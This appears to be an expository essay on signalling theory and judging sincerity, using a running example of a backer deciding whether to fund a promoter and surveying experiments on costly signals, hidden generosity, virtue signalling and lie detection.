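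Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, consider an audience whose members differ in knowledge rather than credulity. In their version of Spence's model, firms see workers' education and also have some direct information about their ability, and some firms are better informed than others. Some able workers skip the extra education, and the better-informed firms hire them. Similarly, a sincere promoter might not give up his profit if an old colleague already knows him well enough to fund the project. A backer who has never met him should therefore be wary of treating the lack of a display as proof of a bad motive.

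### Showing a stake in someone else's welfare

The sincere promoter's 5 comes from what the project does for other people. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, study how a person can show that he has such a stake in someone else's welfare. Their main example is the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women hunt small animals and share the meat so evenly that a good hunter often takes home only a small part of her catch. Women who share generously tend to find generous hunting partners. Barclay and colleagues propose that a hunter who gives up meat shows how much she values the others, who can then trust her with tasks such as minding their children.

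In their model, a sender first decides whether to give up some of his own payoff to help a receiver. The receiver then decides whether to trust him, and if she does, he repays or betrays her trust. The sender's stake V is the weight he puts on her payoff compared with his own. It ranges from 1, when he values her welfare as much as his own, to −1, when he values her loss as much as his own gain.

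Suppose both get 0 if she doesn't trust him and 1 if he repays her trust. If he betrays it, he gets 1.5 and she loses 1. Counting his stake in her payoff, he gets 1 + V by repaying and 1.5 − V by betraying, so he repays if V is above 0.25. If his help is worth b to her, the most he would pay to give it and win her trust is

1 + V(b + 1) if he will repay, and 1.5 + V(b − 1) if he will betray.

The table applies these formulas to three senders.

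| Sender | If she trusts him | Most he would pay for a useless gift | Most he would pay for a gift worth 1 to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friend** (V = 0.8) | Repays | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| **Indifferent** (V = 0) | Betrays | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Enemy** (V = −0.5) | Betrays | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A useless gift costing between 1.5 and 1.8 distinguishes the friend from the indifferent sender. Barclay and colleagues use this to explain why suitors give expensive presents of little practical value. But the enemy will pay more than the friend for a useless gift, because he also enjoys the harm he does by betraying the receiver. If the gift is worth 1 to her, it makes up for that harm, so the enemy will no longer pay extra. The friend will pay more because he is glad that she benefits. Only the friend will give such a gift when it costs between 1.5 and 2.6.

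By the same reasoning, the promoter's fee may work better if he spends it on something useful. Suppose he pays 10 to repair the town hall before asking for the backer's money. A sincere promoter who values the repair at 5 has a net cost of 5, which is less than the 6 he gains from her trust. A manipulator who cares nothing for the town would pay 10 to gain 9. The repair therefore separates the two types even though both keep their profit, which no flat fee could do. It would stop working if the manipulator gained enough in reputation from paying for it.

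The model doesn't require the two people to meet again after the receiver decides whether to trust, but Barclay and colleagues have yet to test its predictions. A person's stake in other people's welfare may also be self-interested. A Martu hunter may value her companions because she depends on them, and a promoter may want the town to prosper because he owns a house there. Evidence of such a stake can satisfy a backer who cares only about how the promoter will spend the money, but it doesn't show whether the promoter is an altruist.

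### Burning money to be believed

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested whether people pay to make their words more credible. They ran an experiment with 220 people in Amsterdam, based on Crawford and Sobel's model. The true number lay between 0 and 10, and the sender's bias was 1, 2 or 4, depending on the version. Besides sending a free message from 0 to 10, the sender could burn points, and the receiver saw how many.

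In theory, senders could reveal the exact number by burning the right number of points. With a bias of 1, a sender gains about 2 points per unit from pushing the receiver's choice slightly above the truth. To remove the temptation to exaggerate, he must have to burn 2 more points to signal each extra unit, so a sender whose number is 10 has to burn 20. With a bias of 4, he would have to burn 80, but a player could earn at most 60 in a round.

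In practice, senders relied mainly on words and burned far less than this. The table shows how often they burned anything in the last 20 of the 45 rounds.

| Bias | Burned points when the number was below 2.5 | Burned points when it was above 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 19% | 38% |
| 4 | 14% | 42% |

Senders with high numbers had the most reason to burn points, because many other senders also sent messages close to 10, which made a truthful 9 or 10 hard to tell from an exaggerated one. Among messages above 9, those sent with burned points were less exaggerated, and receivers discounted them less. With a bias of 1, each point burned was associated with about 0.5 less exaggeration and 0.5 less discounting. Both associations were weaker with larger biases.

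Burning points helped only senders with high numbers, and not by much. With a bias of 4, senders with numbers above 7.5 earned an average of 7.9 when they burned points and 5.5 when they did not. Senders with lower numbers earned less on average when they burned points.

To check that people understood how burning points could help them, de Haan and colleagues ran another version in which senders couldn't send messages for the first 20 rounds. In those rounds, senders burned about 1 point per unit, half of what the theory requires, which conveyed a good deal about their numbers. Once they could also send messages, they soon burned almost no points.

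This shows the backer that people turn to costly displays when words stop working, and that observers notice. But every sender in a given version had the same motive, which the receiver knew. Burning points could work because a sender with a high number had more to gain from a high choice than one with a low number. In the backer's case, though, the manipulator has more to gain from her trust than the sincere optimist does.

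### When imitation gets cheaper

Many displays require effort rather than money. A person who writes a long, thoughtful apology shows that he cared enough to spend time on it and that he understands what he did wrong. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI undermines both kinds of evidence, because someone can now produce the same text from a short instruction without doing any of the thinking.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher (2023), in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar made no difference. The experiment is evidence about how people judge such apologies, but it doesn't show how often a machine-written apology passes for a sincere one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's wider claim is a prediction from signalling theory rather than a measurement.

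Suppose the backer asks for a detailed written plan showing what the town needs. A sincere promoter has thought about this for years, so writing it costs him only 1. A manipulator would have to start from nothing, so it would cost him 10, more than the 9 he would gain. According to the theory, if a machine helps with the writing, the damage to the signal depends on whose costs fall, as the table shows.

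| | Cost to the sincere promoter | Cost to the manipulator | Who writes a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No machine** | 1 | 10 | Only the sincere |
| **It halves both costs** | 0.5 | 5 | Both |
| **It makes the plan equally easy for both** | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |

If the machine halves both costs, the plan still costs the manipulator more than the optimist, but not enough to deter him. The backer could ask for a plan twice as detailed, which would bring the costs back to 1 and 10. She could also keep relying on the original plan for smaller decisions, where a manipulator has less than 5 to gain. If the machine makes the plan equally easy for both, asking for more detail won't help her.

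A sincere promoter who writes the plan himself then gets no credit for it unless he can show he did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the greatest harm to fall on people who have no other way to prove themselves, such as a student in a country without a working system of qualifications, who might once have found a mentor by writing a thoughtful email to a busy professor. So they want clearer ways to tell human writing from machine writing, and wider access to institutions that can vouch for people.

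They also accept that losing some displays may do little harm. Spence recognised that signalling can be wasteful for society, since students may spend years on a course only to show that they could finish it. Whether people are better off without such a display depends on what replaces it.

Even when pitches become easier to write, a manipulator who signs away 7 in profit still loses 7. Backers who can no longer rely on careful letters and plans may therefore ask for more contracts, deposits and fees. A sincere promoter with no savings could have written a careful plan, but he may be unable to pay a fee of 3 even when the project is worth 5 to him.

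## Public generosity, hidden generosity and understatement

The promoter's repair of the town hall was good evidence only while a manipulator would have gained little reputation by paying for it. But most generous acts improve a person's reputation if others hear of them. A backer who learns that the promoter gave money to the local hospital therefore needs to know who else was likely to hear about it.

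Suppose first that promoters give in private and the backer learns of a gift by chance. If 60 per cent of sincere promoters give and 10 per cent of manipulators do, the gift has a likelihood ratio of 6. It raises her belief that the promoter is sincere from 50 to 86 per cent, and she gains 5.7 on average by trusting him. Now suppose the hospital carves its donors' names on a wall. If 80 per cent of sincere promoters and 70 per cent of manipulators then give, a gift raises her belief only to 53 per cent, and she would lose 4 on average by trusting him. The wall helps the hospital by raising the share of promoters who give from 35 to 75 per cent, but the backer can no longer use a gift to decide whom to trust.

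### Three motives behind one gift

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model a person who may give because he cares about others, because he gets a reward or because he wants to look good. He keeps giving until

cost of giving a little more = concern for others + value of the reward + gain in reputation.

An observer who knows what giving costs can work out the total on the right, but not how much each motive contributes to it. People in the model may also want to avoid looking greedy, but only one of the results depends on this.

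Public gifts are hard to interpret because people differ in how much they want a reward or a good reputation. If everyone wanted to look good to the same degree and nobody got a reward, observers could subtract the same amount from every gift and see exactly how much each giver cared.

Take rewards first. Measure a person's concern for others by what he would give with no reward and no audience. Let s be how widely people differ in what the reward is worth to them, divided by how widely they differ in concern for others. If the two vary independently and each follows a bell curve, then observers should put down to concern for others only a share

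w = 1/(1 + s²)

of each extra pound that somebody gives. When s is 1, this share is a half. Doubling the reward doubles s, and the share falls to a fifth.

The same formula applies to differences in how much people want to look good, but when observers discount gifts, a vain person gains less by giving, so vanity distorts the gift less. This makes s equal to xw, where x measures publicity. The table solves the formula for several values of x. Its last column assumes that publicity of x = 2 adds £100 to the average gift.

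| Publicity, x | Part of an extra £100 that observers put down to concern for others | Amount that publicity adds to the average gift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £0 |
| 1 | £68 | £68 |
| 2 | £50 | £100 |
| 10 | £20 | £200 |

Raising publicity from 2 to 10 only doubles the amount it adds to the average gift, because each extra pound improves the giver's reputation less when publicity is higher. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that praise and shame encourage giving, but with diminishing effect as publicity increases.

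Rewards can reduce giving. They attract people who want the money, which lowers the reputation of givers as a group, and some people who would have given for nothing then decide not to give. Bénabou and Tirole discuss an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme.

| Share willing to join | No payment | Payment of about $7 | Payment that they could pass on to a charity |
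|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| **Men** | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The model fits these figures if women care more than men about looking compassionate, because a payment that makes the motive less clear would then deter women more. But Bénabou and Tirole assume this difference rather than measure it.

In the model, refusing a reward in public can fail to clear a promoter of suspicion. Suppose some people care nothing for their image and others care about little else. The first group has no reason to refuse a reward, so observers infer that anyone who refuses belongs to the second. They think him only as generous as the average person, but they think people who give and accept the reward are more generous than that, so nobody refuses. The women who came back when they could pass on their payment seem not to have expected such suspicion.

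How a gift affects a person's reputation also depends on how many people give. Suppose generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the most generous people give. If only a tenth of people give, the givers average 0.95 and the others 0.45, so giving brings honour and not giving means little. If nine tenths give, the givers average 0.55 and the others 0.05, so giving is weak evidence of generosity but not giving looks bad. It looks less bad when non-givers might have an excuse. If one person in five never had the chance to give, and observers can't tell who, the average for non-givers rises from 0.05 to 0.37.

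### What people do when others can see

In an experiment at Princeton, 161 students could raise money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. The experimenters assigned some to the American Red Cross, which most students on campus supported, and others to the National Rifle Association, which most did not. Some students worked in private, while others had to tell the room how much they had raised. Some also earned the same amount for themselves as for the charity. The table gives the average number of pairs of key presses for the Red Cross.

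| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| **Money for the charity only** | 517 | 900 |
| **Equal money for the student** | 737 | 814 |

Without a payment, students worked far harder in public than in private. The payment increased their effort in private but made no significant difference in public. Another group of students averaged 1,290 pairs when they could earn a large bonus, so fatigue doesn't explain why the payment had no significant effect in public. An audience also made no significant difference to unpaid effort for the rifle association, which suggests that students weren't just showing off their speed.

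An onlooker watching a student work unpaid for the Red Cross should have attributed about two fifths of the average effort to the presence of an audience. The experiment measured only effort, so we don't know whether onlookers did so.

In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) gave people a way to hide their choices. One player in each pair divided $20 with a partner, and at the end everyone in the room learned how the money was divided in each pair. Sometimes chance made the decision instead of the player. In one version, chance gave the partner either $1 or $19, with equal probability. The others knew how likely chance was to decide, but not whether it had done so in a particular case. The table shows what the 29 players in this version chose when the decision was theirs.

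| Probability that chance decides | Gave $10 | Gave $1 | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 3% | 17% |
| 75% | 34% | 48% | 10% |

The players who gave $1 were copying what chance might have done. In a second version, where chance gave the partner either nothing or everything, nobody chose to give $1. Giving $1 also hid the player's choice well. By these figures, when chance decided three times in four, an onlooker who saw a partner receive $1 should have put the probability that the player had chosen that amount at only 24 per cent.

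Andreoni and Bernheim explain the equal splits by supposing that people care about fairness and also want to look fair. If so, hardly anyone should give slightly less than half, because they would look unfair and save almost nothing. A backer learns more from the 34 per cent who still gave $10 when they had an excuse than from the 69 per cent who did so without one. She could ask what a promoter did when he could have blamed someone else, such as whether he still made a payment he owed when a bank's mistake gave him a reason to miss it.

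### When a mixed motive counts against the giver

Observers can also discount a gift too heavily. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, had 162 adults read about a man who volunteered several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. When she worked at a homeless shelter, readers rated his morality at 4.75 on a nine-point scale. When she worked at a coffee shop, other readers rated it at 5.62, although he had the same selfish motive and did a good job in both stories. Readers who saw both stories rated him about the same in each, and thought his work at the shelter did more good.

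In a second experiment, 93 people chose between two fundraising firms. One took a flat $10,000, while the other took 5 per cent of what it raised and usually raised more. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in funds to avoid the more profitable firm, compared with $59,090 among those who imagined raising money for a company.

Newman and Cain think people compare a self-interested giver with a selfless one, but don't compare a merely selfish person with anybody. They tested this with a story about a businessman who, to attract customers, either gave millions to charity or spent the same amount on advertising.

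| Average rating of the businessman | Gave to charity | Bought advertising |
|---|---|---|
| **No reminder** | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| **Reminder that he could have done the other** | 6.53 | 5.49 |

The reminder reversed the order. A preregistered replication with 501 people, also called *Tainted altruism*, confirmed the results about the fundraising firms and the businessman.

The effect may reduce charitable donations outside the laboratory. Newman and Cain describe the case of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years and paid him nearly $400,000 a year. After the public learned of his pay, the company collapsed. He reported that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

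Newman and Cain told participants what the man's motive was, while the backer has to infer it. In the hospital wall example, a promoter who gives in public is 53 per cent likely to be sincere, and one who doesn't give is 40 per cent likely to be. The backer shouldn't trust either promoter, but she would be wrong to think worse of the one who gives.

### Observers who take gifts at face value

Other observers make the opposite mistake and assume that people are as generous as their gifts suggest. Cartwright and Patel (2008), in *Public Goods, Social Norms and Naive Beliefs*, model a giver who wants to impress two observers, one rational and one naive. His generosity t lies between 0 and 1, and he would give t if nobody were watching. The naive observer assumes his generosity equals his gift x. The rational one works out what kind of person would give that much. Both think more highly of him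 the more generous they believe he is.

With an audience, almost everyone gives more than t. In one case that Cartwright and Patel calculate, where both observers' opinions matter equally, a person whose generosity t is 0.4 gives 0.6. The naive observer thinks the person's generosity is 0.6, while the rational one correctly infers 0.4.

Naive observers are easy to impress, so one might expect people to give more when more of the audience is naive. The table compares an entirely naive audience with one that has no naive observers, using Cartwright and Patel's formulas with a total weight on reputation of 0.25.

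| True generosity | Gift if only the rational observer matters | Gift if only the naive observer matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The least generous people give more when their audience is naive than when it is rational, because a small gift greatly improves a naive audience's opinion of them. More generous people give less when their audience is naive. A rational audience expects everyone to exaggerate, so a generous person has to give extra to get the credit he deserves, which he doesn't need to do with a naive audience.

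When gifts are capped and people care a lot about their reputation, many give the maximum. In one of Cartwright and Patel's cases, everyone whose generosity is above about 0.2 does so, and a rational observer can then learn little from the largest gift. Cartwright and Patel suggest that a cap could still increase total contributions, because it lets less generous people pass for generous ones.

Below the cap, a rational backer could infer a promoter's generosity from his gift if she knew how much he cared about each kind of observer. In practice she doesn't know this, and a manipulator who is about to ask her for money may care about her opinion much more than other givers do. As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, she then can't tell how much of the gift reflects generosity and how much reflects concern for his image.

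### Saying less than one could

If displays attract suspicion, a person may do better by not making them. Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To modelled this in 2002 and called it countersignalling. In their model, people of middling quality send a costly signal to distinguish themselves from people of low quality. People of the highest quality don't send it, because observers have other information and are unlikely to mistake them for the lowest. Not sending the signal also distinguishes them from people of middling quality. In a familiar example, newly rich people show off their wealth while families with old money do not.

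Suppose there are three equally common kinds of promoter. Devoted promoters care about the town above all, moderate ones care about it somewhat, and manipulators don't care about it at all. The backer's support is worth 12 to a promoter if she thinks he is devoted, 6 if she thinks he is moderate and 0 if she thinks he is a manipulator. Promoters can earn a certificate of public spirit by doing unpaid work for the town, which lowers a devoted promoter's payoff by 1, a moderate one's by 2 and a manipulator's by 7. The backer also asks former partners for a reference. Devoted promoters always get a good one, moderate promoters get one a quarter of the time, and manipulators never do.

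There is an equilibrium in which only the moderate promoters earn the certificate.

| Promoter | Payoff with the certificate | Payoff without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Devoted** | 6 − 1 = 5 | 12 |
| **Moderate** | 6 − 2 = 4 | ¼ × 12 = 3 |
| **Manipulator** | 6 − 7 = −1 | 0 |

The backer takes anyone with a certificate to be moderate. She takes a promoter without one to be devoted if his reference is good and a manipulator if it is bad. A devoted promoter would lose by earning the certificate, even though he could earn it more easily than anyone else.

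Countersignalling needs at least three types, including a middling one. The running example has only two, so a sincere promoter who sends no signal has no middling type to distinguish himself from. Countersignalling also needs information from another source, and the best type must be confident that this information favours him. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To found in an experiment that participants could learn to countersignal.

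A manipulator can imitate this kind of modesty if he can influence the backer's other information. Suppose half the manipulators persuade a friend to pose as a former partner. A promoter with a good reference and no certificate is then devoted with probability two thirds, and the backer's support for him falls from 12 to 8. These manipulators now get 8 without showing a certificate. The backer should therefore choose the referees herself.

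### Hiding a good deed

Some people conceal their good deeds. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which anonymous gifts make up less than 1 per cent of all donations, though people widely consider them the most admirable. They also note that a giver may keep quiet in the hope that others will find out some other way.

Moshe Hoffman, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak studied hidden generosity in 2018 with the signal-burying game. A sender can give a costly signal and make it harder to find, and receivers who find it can tell that he buried it. Burying the signal can benefit him if it shows that he loses little when some people miss it, perhaps because he has plenty of other admirers or mainly wants to impress a choosy few. Receivers would learn nothing extra from the hiding if every sender lost the same amount by being overlooked, or if buried and open signals looked the same.

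In the running example, hiding a gift can help for a simpler reason. Suppose a gift to the hospital costs 6. A sincere promoter values the good it does at 5, so his net cost is 1, while a manipulator gets no such benefit and loses the full 6. If the backer trusted anyone who gave openly, the sincere promoter would come out 5 ahead and the manipulator 3 ahead, so both would give and she would learn nothing from the gift about which type he was.

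Now suppose the promoter gives secretly, the backer has an even chance of finding out, and she trusts him only if she does. The sincere promoter can expect

½ × 6 − 1 = 2,

and the manipulator

½ × 9 − 6 = −1.5.

Only the sincere promoter gives when the chance that the gift is discovered is between one sixth and two thirds. Below that range, giving isn't worthwhile for either type of promoter, and above it the manipulator gives too. Even within the range the test is imperfect, because the backer misses sincere promoters whose gifts aren't discovered. With an even chance of discovery, she misses half of them and gains an average of 2.5 per promoter, rather than the 5 that a perfect test would bring.

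The manipulator's best reply is to make discovery more likely. If he has a friend let the secret slip, so that the backer finds out nine times in ten, he can expect to gain 2.1. Manipulators' gifts are then overrepresented among those the backer discovers. In the example at the start of this section, 60 per cent of sincere promoters give privately. If the backer discovers half of their gifts, she learns of a gift from 30 per cent of them. If 20 per cent of manipulators give and make sure that she finds out, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Discovering a gift then leaves her 60 per cent sure that the promoter is sincere, which is below her threshold.

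She should therefore ask how the news reached her. Finding the gift in the hospital's own accounts is better evidence than hearing about it from the promoter's business partner. Admiring modesty for its own sake would take her reasoning only one step further, and a manipulator who expects this will feign modesty.

### The dispute over virtue signalling

Critics often accuse people of "virtue signalling", or expressing moral views to look good. In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke argue against a closely related practice. They say a person grandstands when he contributes to public moral discussion to make others think him morally respectable. A grandstander need not be lying, since he may believe everything he says.

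Tosi and Warmke describe several forms of moral grandstanding. People repeat a condemnation that others have already made, or find moral faults where there are none. They may also outdo one another, so that if one speaker wants a politician to apologise, the next wants him to resign and a third wants him in prison. Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding makes groups more extreme and wears out people's capacity for outrage. It also makes listeners cynical about moral talk in general, including talk from people who mean it.

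Neil Levy replied in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* that moral talk helps people decide whom to cooperate with, and that wanting to signal virtue doesn't make the signal false. The signal can be honest if it is costly or hard to fake, or if people punish hypocrites. Levy also defends joining in a condemnation, because the number of people who share a view is evidence about whether it is right.

That last argument depends on whether people form their opinions independently, because a copied opinion adds no evidence to the original. When people speak up to improve their reputation, as Tosi and Warmke suppose, they have reason to copy whatever view is popular, so many people expressing the same view may provide little evidence for it.

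Tosi and Warmke are mainly concerned with how grandstanding affects public discussion, whereas Levy's defence concerns what listeners can learn. A listener could learn something true about a speaker from a moral display that still makes the discussion worse. The backer wants to learn about the promoter, so Levy's argument helps a promoter who makes a speech against greed only if a manipulator would lose more by making it than a sincere promoter would.

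Elmore makes a similar distinction in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do good as effectively as possible. She thinks people undervalue signals that take effort and sacrifice, though she doesn't defend cheap talk. Her example is being vegan, which requires planning and regular social sacrifices. She considers it evidence of commitment even for an observer who doubts that it is the best way to help animals. She thinks such signals matter most when nobody can check the results for a long time.

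A commenter on the essay objected that the signals that are hardest to fake can be the most harmful. During China's Cultural Revolution, anyone could chant slogans, but stabbing a "reactionary" professor proved that the attacker was sincere. Elmore would judge people's character by what they believe to be good, but the backer also has to live with the results. If a promoter sells his house to pay for a scheme that would flood half the town, she can be fairly sure that he believes in it, but she should still refuse to back it.

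## Judging sincerity from manner, and the problem of self-deception

A backer who has learned to distrust words and gifts may still think she can judge the promoter by meeting him. She hopes his face, voice or the speed of his answers will reveal a motive he can't hide.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued that there are outward signs of whether a person is honest, and that honest people benefit from them. His example in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) is the blush. Blushing may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who need someone to trust will prefer a person they know blushes when lying.

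Frank later extended the argument to other emotions in a book that Collins (2012) reviews in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Frank sees emotions as commitment devices, which hold people to a course of action they will later want to abandon. Guilt keeps them from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even at a loss to themselves.

If nobody could see that a person was prone to guilt, the trait would only cost him money. Frank's argument depends on honest people being able to recognise one another, so that they can work together and avoid cheats. If they gain more from this than they lose by passing up chances to cheat, they are better off in the long run, even if that is not why they are honest.

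The argument works only while cheats can't imitate the signs well. Suppose 90 per cent of sincere promoters show a warmth the backer can recognise. She needs a likelihood ratio of 2, so she can rely on this warmth as long as no more than 45 per cent of manipulators can fake it. Biologists call a visible marker by which altruists find each other a "green beard", and consider it unstable because a mutant could grow the beard without helping anyone.

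Checking for fakes also takes effort. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes Frank's view that people will invest more in scrutiny when cheats do them more harm. Suppose a careful interview costs the backer 1 and reveals the promoter's motive perfectly. If 80 per cent of promoters are sincere, she gains 7 on average by interviewing them all and 4 by trusting them all. But once more than 95 per cent are sincere, she does better to skip the interview, and the few manipulators get through. Manipulators also have reason to invest in deception when they can gain more from it, so the two sides may enter an arms race.

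*Emotions as strategic signals* rejects the game theory behind Frank's account of how emotions sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating. If guilt makes cheating unattractive to both players, the paper argues, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. It accepts that emotions can help people keep to a plan in games like the stag hunt, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Even then, the backer still has to find out whether the promoter would feel guilt.

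Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) object in *Altruists with Green Beards* that reading people well may not be enough. Players in their experiments predicted one another's choices in the prisoner's dilemma better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to do the same. This result matters by Frank's own standard, which he restates in his reply in the same journal issue (Frank, 2005). He holds that economists should add a motive to their models only if it plausibly doesn't hold people back in competition for resources.

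### How well people read one another

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people could spot cooperators. Students who hadn't met before talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Each then privately chose whether to cooperate or defect, and predicted what the other two would do. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector got $3 and left the other with nothing. A student who planned to defect therefore had reason to seem cooperative. Predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than the researchers expected from chance.

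Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to this way of measuring chance. Suppose 70 per cent of players cooperate, and an observer predicts cooperation at random 80 per cent of the time. The observer will be right in 62 per cent of cases, which is the kind of benchmark the 1993 experiment used. But an observer who predicted cooperation for everyone would be right in 70 per cent of cases, 8 percentage points above the benchmark, without judging any player individually.

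Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, avoided this problem by asking whether people predict cooperation more often for cooperators than for defectors. They combined the 1993 experiment with two by other researchers and three of their own. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected. But the results varied widely. One of their own experiments gave an odds ratio of 0.9, no better than guessing, and another gave 4.

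An odds ratio of 2.2 helps the backer less than it might seem to. If observers trusted 70 per cent of cooperators, they would also trust about 52 per cent of defectors. A backer who read promoters equally well would be only 58 per cent sure of a promoter who made a good impression. To be two-thirds sure with the same odds ratio, she would have to trust only about one sincere promoter in six and one manipulator in thirteen.

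People are only slightly better than chance at telling whether a statement is a lie. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

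If the backer is typical, her impression that a promoter is truthful has a likelihood ratio of 61/53, or 1.15. It raises her belief from 50 to less than 54 per cent, and she would still lose about 4 on average by trusting him. If five people independently judged him truthful, their combined ratio would just reach 2. But Slepian and Ames (2016) note that people tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy, so her friends would probably make the same mistakes.

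It is also hard to find people who are better at detecting lies. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that individuals barely differ in this ability. Police officers and judges have generally done no better than students, although Belot and colleagues cite research in which some trained officers did better. Psychologists have studied 158 possible signs of lying and found that most are unrelated to it and most of the others are only weakly related.

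Belot and colleagues studied people with more to gain from seeming honest. They showed 169 people episodes of a Dutch television game in which two finalists privately chose to share or grab a prize, typically about €1,700. As in *Golden Balls*, a lone grabber took everything, and two grabbers got nothing. The viewers estimated the probability that each finalist would share. Their estimates averaged 7 percentage points higher for finalists who shared than for those who grabbed.

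When Belot and colleagues asked about the show as a whole, viewers guessed on average that 43 per cent of finalists shared, which was exactly right. But their estimates for the individual finalists they had watched averaged 52 per cent. Seeing a person may have made them more trusting in general, so the backer should be careful how much weight she gives a pleasant meeting.

The viewers also gave too little weight to the most useful evidence, which was whether a finalist volunteered a promise to share.

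| What the finalist said | Share who kept to sharing the prize | Viewers' average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Promised without being asked** | 73% | 55% |
| **Promised when the host asked** | 26% | 52% |
| **Made no promise** | 28% | 50% |

By these figures, a volunteered promise had a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, far higher than any the viewers achieved by judging a finalist's manner. A backer can't assume that promoters' promises are as informative, because manipulators who ask for money for a living may volunteer promises routinely.

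Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people clips of *Golden Balls* contestants talking before they chose to split or steal. When one contestant who split was compared with one who stole, viewers rated the splitter as more likely to split about 54 per cent of the time. Telling viewers the answer after each clip didn't make them much better. A computer program ranked such pairs correctly 71 per cent of the time. It used the contestants' faces, voices and words, but also the size of the prize and whether the contestant had made a promise, so the result doesn't show how much a face alone reveals.

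Viewers relied more on the program's warnings when they saw them before the clip than after it. A backer who wants to use such a program should therefore consult it before she meets the promoter. But the contestants hadn't practised fooling a program, as a manipulator might.

The evidence on faces is also mixed. Some experiments have found that people can predict cooperation from cropped photographs of faces, but not from passport-style photographs that also show hair and clothes. Slepian and Ames describe a long dispute over whether people who look untrustworthy behave worse. They also examine whether people's behaviour depends on how they expect others to judge them. If it does, a face could predict behaviour without revealing anything about inborn character.

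The results disagree partly because the experiments differ. In a typical study of lying, the experimenter tells people to lie, so they may have little guilt to show, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma choose for themselves whether to betray someone. Sparks and colleagues suggest that predictions are more accurate after a conversation in person than from a video, and when the players already know about the game as they talk; until they know, they have no plan to reveal.

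The way researchers record predictions also affects the results. When Belot and colleagues reduced each estimate to a yes or no, their viewers were right only 52 per cent of the time, and the 7-point difference was hardly visible. Such a small ability can be real but of little use to somebody deciding whether to hand over money.

Judging people by how truthful they seem can encourage lying. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023), senders who knew the correct answer to a political question told receivers either that answer or a false one. Thaler paid some senders more if the receiver rated them as truthful. These senders were 7.3 percentage points more likely to lie than the others, because they told receivers what suited the receivers' party. The receivers rated both groups as equally truthful. A promoter who wants to seem sincere may likewise tell the backer what she already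 hopes is true.

### Helping without asking the price

The promoter's manner may still reveal how he makes decisions. In Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game, a partner who cooperates without checking how much she could gain by cheating earns trust because she gives up the chance to cheat when the gain is large.

People seem to notice whether someone deliberates before helping. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which readers thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitated first. They also point out that deliberating tends to slow a person's reactions, widen the pupils and raise the heart rate, which an observer may be able to detect. Their computer simulations suggest that nobody has to plan this behaviour. When players copied whatever had worked for others, some populations settled on cooperating without looking at what they could gain by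 defecting, and on leaving partners who did look.

Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested the idea with people in 2016, as Bownds (2016) describes in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Participants could help someone else with or without first considering the cost, and others then decided how far to trust them. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Those who did so both seemed and were more trustworthy. But if being watched makes people calculate less, some of them are doing it to impress others.

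How much a show of sincerity matters depends on how easily a partner can secretly look at what cheating would gain. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 1 to the first player and another round follows nine times in ten, so the relationship is worth 10. Cheating would gain her 3 in 60 per cent of rounds and 16 in the others, or 8.2 on average. If her partner would leave as soon as she looked, she does best to cooperate without looking.

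Now suppose that her partner can't see her look. She can then cooperate whenever the temptation is 3 and cheat the first time it is 16. If V is what she expects from this plan,

V = 0.6(1 + 0.9V) + 0.4 × 16, so V is about 15.2.

This is better than the 10 she gets by being honest. Honesty remains her best plan only if her partner notices at least 44 per cent of her secret looks and leaves on seeing one.

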